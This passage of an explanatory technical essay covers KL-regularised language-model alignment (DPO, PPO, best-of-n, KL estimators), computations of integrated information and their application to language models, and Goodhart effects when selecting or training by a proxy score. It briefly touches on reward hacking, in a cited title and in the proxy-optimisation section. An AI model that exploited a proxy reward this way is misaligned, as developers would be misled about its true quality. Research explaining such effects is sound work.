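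Suppose the starting model gives two responses with equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = (e+1)/2 = 1.86$, and the optimal policy gives the better response with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.73$. The objective is 0.62 for this policy and 0.50 for the starting model. A policy that always gives the better response scores $1 - \log 2 = 0.31$, less than the starting model.

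### A sum over every possible text

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and $Z$ has a term for each of them and for each response of any other length. Each term is easy to compute, but there are too many to add up. A developer can therefore calculate exactly how much more likely one response is than another under the optimal policy, but not the probability of either.

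Since $Z$ is the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the starting model's responses, one can estimate it by sampling, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does. This works if good responses are fairly common. But suppose one response in a million has reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and $\beta = 0.05$. Then $Z$ is about 486, and the best policy gives the rare response 99.8 per cent of the time. A sample of 1,000 responses will almost certainly miss it and give an estimate of 1. Repeated estimates would probably also be 1, so their variance wouldn't reveal the error.

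Knowing $Z$ wouldn't be enough to generate text from the optimal policy either. A language model writes one token at a time, and the right probability for each next token depends on a similar sum over all the text that could follow it.

### Training towards the optimum

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO avoid computing the sum. They sample responses from the current model, score each one by $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The average score estimates $J_\beta(\pi)$, which is a lower bound on the best possible value, $\beta\log Z$. Developers can tell which of two trained models is closer to this value, because $\log Z$ cancels in the comparison, but not how close either one is.

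The shortfall can be substantial. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 models to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Their method achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. PPO must therefore have fallen short of the optimum by at least that difference.

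*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different method, used to train the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2. In each round, the method fits the model's log-probabilities to the formula for the optimum, but with the average reward in place of $\beta\log Z$. In the two-response example, the average reward is 0.5. The correct value of $\beta\log Z$ is 0.51 when $\beta = 10$, 0.62 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.93 when $\beta = 0.1$, so the substitution is accurate only under a strong penalty.

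With $\beta = 1$, the substituted formula gives the two responses probabilities of 0.82 and 0.30. These add up to more than 1, so no model can match both, and the best fit gives the better response a probability of 0.71. Xu and colleagues prove that this fit is the exact optimum of another objective, which adds a penalty on large relative changes in probability. The difference matters more when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$, the worse response has a probability of 0.33 per cent after one round, compared with 0.0045 per cent under the intended optimum. Xu and colleagues regard the smaller changes as an advantage because they make training less sensitive to sampling error. In their tests on mathematics, the method did better than a standard policy-gradient method.

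### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues' method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), starts from people's choices between pairs of responses. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

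Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z$, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\Big).$$

DPO puts the model being trained in place of $\pi_\beta$ and adjusts its weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In the two-response example, people choose the better response 73 per cent of the time, and DPO with $\beta = 1$ gives that response a probability of 0.73, which is the exact optimum.

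In general, DPO finds the optimum if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, there are enough comparisons to link all the responses and measure how often each one wins, the network can represent $\pi_\beta$, and training reaches the lowest loss. Real data sets have far too few comparisons. Suppose people compare the two responses ten times and choose the better one every time, which has a 4 per cent chance. The loss then keeps falling as the probability of the better response approaches 1, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty no longer limits how far the model moves from the starting model. When a pair is compared only once, one response is certain to win every comparison.

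A limited network can cause errors even with unlimited data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe a model with one weight $\theta$, which gives three responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and $\theta$ starts at 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to make the first more likely. This also makes the second response, which is the best, less likely. With $\beta = 10$, DPO ends near $\theta = 0.1$ and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97, whereas the objective is highest near $\theta = -0.05$. A language model has billions of weights, but far fewer than the number of possible responses, so it can't represent every distribution either. It is less clear how much this matters in practice,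 though Gopalan and colleagues report that a corrected version of DPO predicted held-out preferences better.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same objective only if the exact optimum favours the responses people prefer. The optimum may not favour them. For example, if the better response starts with a probability of 0.1, the optimum with $\beta = 1$ raises it only to 0.23. But with unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO also ends at 0.23, so the two methods still agree in that case. The example is better evidence against the assumption that a model trained by either method will favour what people prefer.

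### Taking the best of n samples

*Best-of-n sampling* draws $n$ responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the weights. In the two-response example, it returns the better response with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is 0.75 for $n = 2$, and no $n$ gives exactly 0.73. Only the order of the rewards matters, so rewards of 1,000 and 0 would give the same result, whereas the exact optimum would change.

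Let $F(y)$ be the share of the starting model's responses whose reward is no higher than that of $y$. If ties are negligible, best-of-n multiplies the probability of $y$ by $nF(y)^{n-1}$. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses this formula to compare best-of-n with the exact optimum, which multiplies the probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The two factors are equal for every response only if the reward $r(y)$ is $\beta(n-1)\log F(y)$ plus a constant. Best-of-n is therefore the exact optimum for a reward based on rank, which is usually not the reward the developer chose.

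Best-of-n may still make nearly the best trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose starting probabilities, from worst to best, are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-2 changes these to 0.09, 0.72 and 0.19. It beats the starting model 62.6 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, at a KL divergence of 0.145. The smallest KL divergence that achieves the same win rate is 0.133, with probabilities of 0.12, 0.65 and 0.23.

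Small changes to the procedure bring it closer to the optimum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) picks one of the $n$ responses at random, giving better ones a higher probability, and proves that the KL divergence from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a random number of responses and comes within 0.007 of the optimum's KL divergence from the starting model.

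### How far best-of-n has moved

Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward against the KL divergence from the starting model, which they treat as the distance travelled. They measure it in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). For best-of-n, many have used the formula

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of the multiplier $nF^{n-1}$, which is $\log n + (n-1)\log F$. Without ties, $F$ has the same distribution as the largest of $n$ numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so $\log F$ averages $-1/n$ and the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

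The formula overstates the distance if the starting model is likely to produce the same response more than once. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is always an upper bound, and they use the two-response case to show that the error can grow without limit.

| $n$ | Average reward | Formula | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
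| 256 | 1.00 | 4.55 | 0.69 |

On a plot, the formula moves best-of-n to the right and makes it look inefficient. With only two responses, the average reward determines the KL divergence, so every method lies on the same curve. A trained model with an average reward of 0.99 is at 0.64 nats, but the formula puts best-of-16 at 1.84 nats, almost three times as far for the same reward. Between $n = 16$ and $n = 256$, the plotted divergence increases by another 2.7 nats, although the policy hardly changes. If the true reward starts to fall at some KL divergence, the plot may show the fall starting at too high a value.

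This error therefore cannot explain a published result in which best-of-n beats reinforcement learning, but it may explain the opposite result. A developer who only wants to guarantee that a model has not moved too far from the starting model can also use the bound safely.

The formula is accurate for long, varied responses. If no response has a starting probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is about 0.0005 nats for $n = 16$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The formula was already loose at about $n = 20$ for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answering "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the starting probability of the selected response, and it followed the true value closely in their tests. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the estimator is also an upper bound on average. Its estimates can vary a lot between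 runs if a rare, high-reward response appears in only some of them.

### Estimating the distance of a trained model

No such formula exists for a trained model, and the exact KL divergence is another sum over every possible text. The obvious estimator, K1, samples responses from the trained model and averages $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$. It is unbiased but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence can't. John Schulman popularised two alternatives. K2 averages half the square of the same logarithm and is slightly biased. K3 adds $\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$ to the logarithm before averaging, so the estimate stays unbiased and is never negative.

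K3 often has a lower variance than K1, but *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that K3's variance can be unbounded. If the trained model has almost stopped giving a response that the starting model gives often, the ratio $\pi_0/\pi$ is enormous on the rare occasions when that response is sampled. The paper's estimator also samples responses, but at each position it computes the exact KL divergence over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled token. Summing over 100,000 tokens is feasible, and the models have already computed the probabilities. The estimator is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than K1's.

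### A correct value with a wrong gradient

Training also needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and differentiating a good estimate of the divergence can give a bad gradient. The model's weights affect the KL divergence in two ways, by changing the log probability ratio for each response and by changing how often the model gives that response. Standard differentiation software treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it misses the second effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports this mistake in several widely used open-source projects.

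Suppose a model with one weight $\theta$ gives the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. It started at $\theta = 0$ and is now at $\theta = 1$, where that probability is 0.73. A developer can add the estimate to the training loss and differentiate it, or subtract it from the reward as a plain number. The second method captures only the effect on how often the model gives each response. The table shows averages over many samples.

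| Estimator | Value | Gradient through the loss | Gradient through the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.197 |
| K2 | 0.104 | 0.197 | −0.024 |
| K3 | 0.111 | 0.231 | −0.034 |
| Exact | 0.111 | 0.197 | 0.197 |

K1 has the right value, but using it in the loss adds only noise to the gradient. K2 gives the right gradient in the loss, although its value is wrong. Using K3 in the loss gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which swaps the two models. Using K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign here, so the penalty pushes the model further from its starting point.

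The popular training method GRPO uses K3 in the loss. The swapped penalty has a different optimum, and Tang and Munos confirmed in small simulations that training with K3 in the loss ends up there. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, this optimum gives the better response a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.73. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the worse response a probability of 4.8 per cent, about a thousand times the intended 0.0045 per cent.

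The effect of using K3 in the loss depends on how far the model moves from its start. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, and when it stayed close to its start, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against KL divergence. When they trained the model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, which was much further away, training with K3 made little progress.

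Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training was often unstable with K1 in the loss, and it partially or completely collapsed with K3 in the reward. Training with K3 in the loss was stable but produced less accurate models than K1 in the reward. With $\beta = 0.05$, K1 in the reward improved Qwen's accuracy by 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions, in relative terms, and Llama's by 16 and 4 per cent. These gains in test accuracy don't show how close either model came to the exact optimum.

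Several later methods get both the value and the gradient right. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) computes the most likely next tokens exactly and samples the rest. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) points out that a developer who wants the swapped penalty can avoid the problem by sampling from the fixed model, because training doesn't change how often that model gives each response.

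Adding up the correct gradients for individual tokens doesn't give the correct gradient for a whole response, because each token also affects the KL divergence at later positions. Large training runs often introduce another error by using responses from a slightly older copy of the model. Shah and colleagues note that in that case none of the four set-ups they tested gives the right gradient, not even K1 in the reward.

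## Integrated information and the measures used in its place

A language model's statements about its own experience are poor evidence of whether it has any, because training shapes them. A formula that derived consciousness from a system's structure would avoid this problem. The most detailed candidate is *integrated information theory* (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. Under IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that it constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately, an amount Tononi calls Φ (phi).

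The theory starts from properties that its supporters think every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and turns them into requirements on physical systems. Tononi's group has revised the formula, publishing version 2.0 in 2008, version 3.0 in 2014 and version 4.0 in 2023, so a result about one version may not hold for another.

### Building Φ from two nodes

Version 2.0 is the easiest to calculate by hand. An example is a system of two nodes, A and B, that are each 0 or 1 and copy each other's state at every step. Currently, A is 1 and B is 0.

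1. Assume that all four past states were equally likely, and work out what the present state reveals about them. Here the past state must have been A = 0 and B = 1, so it has probability 1.
2. Cut the system into parts and replace whatever one part received from another with random noise. A's present state came from B, so by itself it reveals nothing about A's past. The same goes for B. The separate parts therefore give each past state a probability of 1/4.
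3. Compute the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is $\log_2\frac{1}{1/4} = 2$ bits.
4. Repeat this for every possible cut, and keep the one that loses the least.

Two nodes allow only one cut, so Φ is 2 bits. If each node copied itself instead, the parts would determine the past as well as the whole, and Φ would be 0. Step 4 matters in larger systems. For example, two copying pairs with no link between them are not one integrated system, and the cut between the pairs shows this because it loses no information.

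Averaged over present states, the loss from a cut into parts $M^1, M^2, \dots$ is

$$\varphi = I(X_{t-1}; X_t) - \sum_k I(M^k_{t-1}; M^k_t),$$

where $X_t$ is the state of the whole system at time $t$ and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another.

The number of cuts grows quickly with the number of nodes. Eight nodes can be cut into two parts in 127 ways and into two or more parts in 4,139 ways. For sixteen nodes, the counts are 32,767 and about 10 billion. For 100 nodes, there are about $6\times10^{29}$ cuts into two parts alone.

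Version 3.0 considers effects as well as causes, for every group of nodes. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) works through a network of three nodes. A comes on if B or C was on, B comes on if both A and C were on, and C comes on if exactly one of A and B was on. If only A is on now, only C will be on at the next step. A cut that replaces B's inputs with noise gives B a 1/4 chance of coming on, which moves a quarter of the probability to a different state. No other cut changes this effect less, so the effect's value is 1/4.

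After repeating this for every group's causes and effects, the program cuts the network itself, recalculates everything and measures the total change. The cut that causes the smallest change gives Φ = 1.92. The program then repeats the whole analysis for every subset of the network, because under the theory, when two sets of nodes overlap, only the one with the higher Φ can be conscious.

Φ also depends on the current state. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (Virmani and Nagaraj, 2016) lists its value for all eight states of this network. When the network moves from "only A is on" to "only C is on", Φ drops from the highest value, 1.92, to the lowest, 0.25.

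Versions 3.0 and 4.0 also require a search over *grainings*. For a brain, a graining specifies whether the units are neurons, parts of neurons or groups of neurons, how long a time step lasts, and which differences count as different states. Under the theory, the correct graining is the one that gives the highest integrated information. Barrett and colleagues explain that version 4.0 uses separate quantities to determine where consciousness is located and how much of it there is.

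### PyPhi's shortcuts

Tononi's group wrote the software PyPhi to calculate Φ. Mayner and colleagues estimate that in the worst case each extra node multiplies the running time by about 53, which limits exact calculations to networks of about 10 to 12 nodes. One of their two shortcuts, "cut one", considers only cuts that separate a single node from the rest. Each cut acts in one direction, so this leaves $2n$ cuts to check instead of $2^n - 2$. For networks whose nodes are connected in a ring, the table gives the number of cuts of the full network and the time to analyse the network and its subsets on 32 processor cores.

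| Nodes | All cuts | Time | "Cut one" | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 s | 6 | 1 s |
| 5 | 30 | 16 s | 10 | 12 s |
| 7 | 126 | 2.75 h | 14 | 0.63 h |

Φ is a minimum over all cuts, so "cut one", which tries only the cuts that separate a single node, gives an upper bound. It is exact for three nodes, because every cut then separates a single node. The bound can be very loose for a network of two weakly linked pairs in which the nodes of each pair copy each other. The least damaging cut runs between the pairs, but separating any single node breaks a pair. If the bound is looser for one subset of a network than for another, the program may also pick the wrong subset as the conscious one.

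The other shortcut, "no new concepts", saves work after each cut. Cutting a network can create causes and effects in groups of nodes that previously did nothing beyond what their parts did. The shortcut ignores these new groups and re-examines only those that already counted. Mayner and colleagues report that the result is often accurate, because such new groups are rare in many kinds of system, but it may be above or below the true Φ, and they give no limit on the error.

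### Measures for recorded data

To calculate Φ exactly, a researcher has to know what would follow every possible state of the system. Nobody can put a brain into every possible state, so Adam Barrett and Anil Seth proposed in 2011 to use the frequencies of the states that actually occur in a recording. The formula for $\varphi$ above then gives the *whole-minus-sum* measure. They also proposed a version based on uncertainty, now usually called *stochastic interaction*:

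$$\tilde\varphi = \sum_k H(M^k_{t-1} \mid M^k_t) - H(X_{t-1} \mid X_t),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the past once the present is known. The two formulas are equivalent when all past states are equally likely, but not for recorded frequencies.

Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, set two limits for any such measure: it should never be negative, and it should never exceed the information that the whole system's present state carries about its past. The whole-minus-sum measure can be negative. If the two copying nodes start at (0, 1), they alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The whole carries 1 bit about its past, but so does each node, so the measure is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. Stochastic interaction can exceed the upper limit. If two unconnected nodes both display the result of a new shared coin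 flip at each step, the present carries no information about the past, but the measure is 1 bit.

Oizumi and colleagues' own measure, Φ\*, stays within both limits. It is the information lost when the past is inferred from the present using a model that treats the parts as independent, rather than the true probabilities. If all past states are equally likely, Φ\* equals the Φ of version 2.0.

A measure that respects the limits can still be inaccurate. For the alternating nodes, Φ\* is 0, because each node's own alternation is enough to work out its past, but the exact Φ is 2 bits. Two nodes that each invert *their own* state can produce the same recording, alternating between (0, 1) and (1, 0), but their exact Φ is 0. No formula can therefore distinguish a Φ of 2 bits from a Φ of 0 using this recording alone. A little noise would eventually take the nodes through all four states and reveal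 the difference, but a brain has far too many states for any recording to cover.

Several other candidates exist:

- The *geometric measure*, $\Phi_G$, is the smallest KL divergence between the system's behaviour and that of any system with no influences between the parts.
- *Integrated synergy* is the information about the future that the parts provide only in combination. There is no agreed formula for it, because researchers disagree about how to define the information that parts share.
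- *Causal density* is the average transfer entropy between pairs of nodes, taking the other nodes into account.

Tegmark's *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) classifies the possible definitions by the choices they involve. These choices allow 420 combinations, but Tegmark finds that only a handful have a minimum set of attractive properties. His shortlist includes a measure that is equivalent to stochastic interaction when calculated from recorded frequencies. Oizumi and colleagues had rejected stochastic interaction. Tegmark treats noise shared by two nodes as one way they fail to be separate, while Oizumi and colleagues don't want to count it as integration.

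### The same change, opposite results

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six candidate measures on simulated networks and found that no two agreed in every analysis, so the choice between them may matter.

Their simplest network has two nodes. At each step, a node's new value is 0.4 times the sum of both old values, plus random noise. The experimenter can make the noise in the two nodes more or less correlated, as if it came from a common source. The table gives the values, in bits, that their formulas give for the four measures that are easy to calculate here.

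| Measure | Noise correlation 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | 0.12 | −0.29 | −0.65 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| Integrated synergy | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Causal density | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| *Information in the whole system* | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

As the correlation rises, stochastic interaction quadruples and the other three measures fall. Φ\* also falls, and the geometric measure doesn't change. A researcher could therefore report that integration rose, fell or stayed constant, depending on the measure.

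Whether a measure rises or falls with noise correlation can also depend on the network. Φ\* falls with noise correlation in the two-node network but rises with it, on average, in random networks of eight nodes. Synergy falls in both cases, but it rises slightly in an eight-node network that earlier researchers had designed to have a high whole-minus-sum value. A simple one-way ring scored higher than that designed network on the whole-minus-sum measure itself when the connections were scaled to be strong, but lower when they were weaker.

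Mediano and colleagues think synergy, Φ\* and causal density are the most promising of the six measures, because these three were highest in networks where the nodes were neither independent nor fully synchronized. This is a reason to use them as measures of complexity, but not evidence that they track Φ, and Mediano and colleagues warn against treating any of the six as an approximation of it.

They avoided one source of disagreement by considering only cuts into equal halves. With unequal parts, a formula must correct for the fact that a small part can't carry much information, and the known corrections make the results unstable. Eight nodes have 35 equal cuts and 100 nodes have about $5\times10^{28}$, so even this restricted search soon becomes impossible without a further shortcut. They mistakenly state that the number of equal cuts grows only as $n^2$, which would make large networks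 manageable.

Compression is another way to avoid the search. Virmani and Nagaraj feed first a random and then a constant signal into one node, record the other nodes, and measure how much less compressible the random signal makes their output. They repeat this for each node and combine the differences into a measure called $\Phi^C$, so a network of $n$ nodes needs only $n$ cuts. Across networks of three to five logic gates, $\Phi^C$ gave a similar ranking to the average of Φ (version 3.0) over all states. $\Phi^C$ hardly depends on the current state, which they count as an advantage. But in version 3.0 an experience belongs to a system in a particular state, so a measure that hardly varies with the state can at best approximate an average. A follow-up by Jois and Nagaraj (2017), *Simulation Study of Two Measures of Integrated Information*, emphasises the differences between the two measures.

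*Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying* (Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates how much a disturbance changes the length of the shortest program that reproduces a system's behaviour. In practice this means subtracting one upper bound on that length from another, which has the same problem as the prequential estimates of a network's complexity.

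### Systems with memory

Barrett and colleagues argue that better data would not help to approximate Φ for a brain, because Φ has no defined value there. The formula requires the probability of the next state given only the present one. For example, a lamp might always return to the state it was in two steps earlier. If it is on now and has been on all along, it will be on at the next step, but if it has been blinking, it will be off. If both histories are equally likely, the probability that it will be on is 1/2. The formula doesn't specify which history to assume, so Φ is undefined for this lamp and for any other system whose future depends on more than its present state, including brains at the scales neuroscientists use to model them.

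Tegmark points out that one can remove a finite memory by counting past states as part of the present one. The lamp's state then becomes a pair of its current and previous states, which swap places at each step. This is again the network of two copying nodes, which has a Φ of 2 bits in version 2.0.

The trick gives a number for one chosen description of the lamp. Version 4.0 requires the maximum over all grainings, and Barrett and colleagues object that even one graining with memory leaves this maximum undefined. Treating all possible histories as equally likely doesn't always work either, because for some systems the result never settles as the histories get longer. A theorist could exclude grainings with memory from the search, but that would change the theory. Barrett and colleagues suspect the only solution is a formula that uses the present state alone. Continuous quantities such as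 voltages cause a separate problem, since there is no uniform distribution over a quantity without fixed limits.

If they are right, everything that researchers have computed from brain recordings is a proxy for Φ. Tononi and colleagues wrote in a 2022 reply to critics that approximations of Φ work on experimental data, and Barrett and colleagues cite this as an example of the mistake. The paper on PyPhi, which Tononi co-wrote, is more careful and warns that probabilities estimated from recordings such as EEG (electrical signals from the scalp) may not meet the theory's assumptions, including the absence of memory. The software is meant for probabilities obtained by intervention, where an experimenter puts the system into each state and observes what follows. Intervention would distinguish the copying nodes from the inverting ones, which answers the objection about recordings, but the objection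 about memory remains because the lamp's next state would still depend on its history.

Supporters' better reply is that some of the theory's predictions don't require a value of Φ. One is that switching off neurons that are already silent can change an experience. Barrett and colleagues agree that an experiment on this would test a core claim, and a group of laboratories is preparing one.

Even an exact Φ might be hard to interpret. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a large enough grid of inactive logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Barrett and colleagues try to soften this conclusion by reading the theory to imply that the grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space, so a high Φ doesn't by itself imply a rich experience. This defence is incompatible with treating Φ as a simple scale of consciousness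 with a person near the top.

### A clinical index that doesn't need the theory

The most successful measure inspired by the theory is the *perturbational complexity index* (PCI), which Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013. A magnetic pulse stimulates one area of the brain while electrodes on the scalp record the response. The researchers average the responses to many pulses and compress the resulting pattern across space and time with the Lempel–Ziv method, which underlies common file compressors. PCI is the compressed length, adjusted so that values from different recordings are comparable. If the response stays local or looks the same everywhere, it compresses well and PCI is low. Averaging removes most of the random noise, which would compress badly and could make PCI misleadingly high.

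The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is reliably lower in people who are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia than in people who are awake. Doctors have also used it to assess patients with brain injuries who can't respond. In a 2016 study, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues chose a PCI threshold using people known to be conscious or unconscious. The threshold correctly classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious.

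This evidence would stand even if integrated information theory were false, because it comes from comparing PCI, without using Φ, with cases in which doctors can independently establish whether someone is conscious. For the same reason, it supports the theory only weakly. Barrett and colleagues note that the results fit a much more modest version of the theory equally well, and arguably also its rival, global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain. PCI is related to an earlier version of Φ in some small systems of logic gates, but the two cannot be related in a realistic model of a whole brain if Φ is undefined there.

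### Language models and the chips that run them

Researchers have nevertheless applied the theory's formulas to language models. In *Can Consciousness Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, Li (2025) calculated quantities from versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the theory on sequences of internal representations. The data came from theory-of-mind tests, which ask what a character in a story believes or intends. Li checked whether these quantities were related to test performance, and compared them with an analysis of the same representations that did not involve consciousness. Li found no statistically significant sign of consciousness. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the results of such work as negative or inconclusive.

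A negative result of this kind is weak evidence, because the calculation has to leave out most of the model. A single layer of a large model has thousands of activations, while PyPhi can handle about a dozen on-off nodes. The activations at each position in a text also depend directly on those at all earlier positions, so unless the state is defined to include them, Φ is undefined for the same reason as in a brain.

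*Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers* (2024) instead uses the whole-minus-sum formula, with the cut that minimises it after a correction for unequal parts. This measure can handle more activations, but it can be negative, and Mediano and colleagues found it erratic. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) proposes a training reward based on the theory's ideas. If a model's score rose after such training, the simplest explanation would be that the training had optimised the score.

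Mayner and colleagues prove that in version 3.0 of the theory, Φ is exactly zero for any network in which some node can't influence another, even indirectly. Within a single step, a transformer passes information from its first layer to its last and never back, so considered as an abstract network it has a Φ of zero, and no estimate is needed. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) gives the absence of feedback as one of three reasons why Google's chatbot LaMDA could not be conscious according to the theory. Generating text does create a loop, because each chosen token becomes part of the next input, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most 17 bits.

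The theory's supporters would reject all these calculations, including the one that gives zero, as evidence about a real AI system. They hold that the theory applies to physical causes, so it has to be applied to the chip. A network's activations are numbers that the chip stores and updates, and they don't act on one another as neurons do. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues analyse a simple computer that exactly reproduces the behaviour of a small network of logic units. They conclude that the computer and the network can behave identically without having the same experience, whatever network the computer simulates. They argue that a computer could likewise reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in that person's brain, without reproducing the person's experience. Different hardware,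 with physical feedback between its units, might have a high Φ while running the same model.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) challenges this position with a thought experiment in which artificial devices gradually replace a person's neurons. If each device does exactly what the old neuron did, the person will continue to describe vivid experiences. Yet if the replacements end up as a program on a conventional computer, the theory implies that those experiences have disappeared at some point. Adrien Doerig and colleagues' "unfolding argument" (2019) makes a related objection, about evidence. For any network with feedback there is one without feedback that gives the same outputs, so no experiment on behaviour could confirm that one is conscious and the other isn't. Findlay and colleagues accept that systems with the same behaviour can differ in experience,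 and regard this as a consequence of the theory, not a flaw in it.

Given this dispute, a Φ-like number computed from a language model's activations is little evidence about whether the model is conscious. If the theory is true, consciousness depends on the hardware, but the same activations would give the same number on any chip. If the theory is false, there is no particular reason to connect the number with consciousness. Someone could defend a modified theory that applies to computations, but would then have to show that its measure tracks consciousness in software. PCI passed a test of this kind in people, which was possible because doctors already knew which of them were conscious. Nobody knows this for any AI model, so the test cannot be run on language models. The number can still measure how strongly one group of activations predicts another, which may interest someone who studies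 how the model works.

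## Choosing and training by a proxy

A substitute that is accurate on average is usually less accurate for whatever scores highest on it. Suppose 100 candidates each have a true value $V$ and an error $X$, drawn independently from standard normal distributions, and a researcher sees only the score $U = V + X$. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. The scores vary $\sqrt2$ times as much as the true values, so the highest score averages 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the variation, so on average half of any score is true value:

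$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u = \frac{u}{2}.$$

The winner's true value is therefore about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error, even though the errors of all 100 candidates average zero. The same happens when a researcher tries many circuits and reports the one with the best score.

Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, which would give an average true value of 0. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores 5.45 and has a true value of 2.72, so a longer search raises both the true value and the amount by which the score overstates it. This is a mild case of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

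### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Suppose the true values are still normal, but each error is a number that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ (for $x \ge 1$), minus its mean of 1.5. The variance of this error is 0.75, so the score is more accurate on average than before. But among a million candidates, the largest error is typically about 110 and the second largest about 80, while the true values nearly all lie between −5 and 5. The candidate with the largest error therefore nearly always gets the highest score. The top-scoring candidate's true value averages about 0.04, compared with 3.4 when the errors are normal.

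Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the true gain can vanish altogether. If one accepts only candidates that score at least $t$, their average true value returns to that of the whole population as $t$ rises, given four assumptions:

1. The true value and the error are independent.
2. The true value has a finite mean.
3. The error is *subexponential*, which means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
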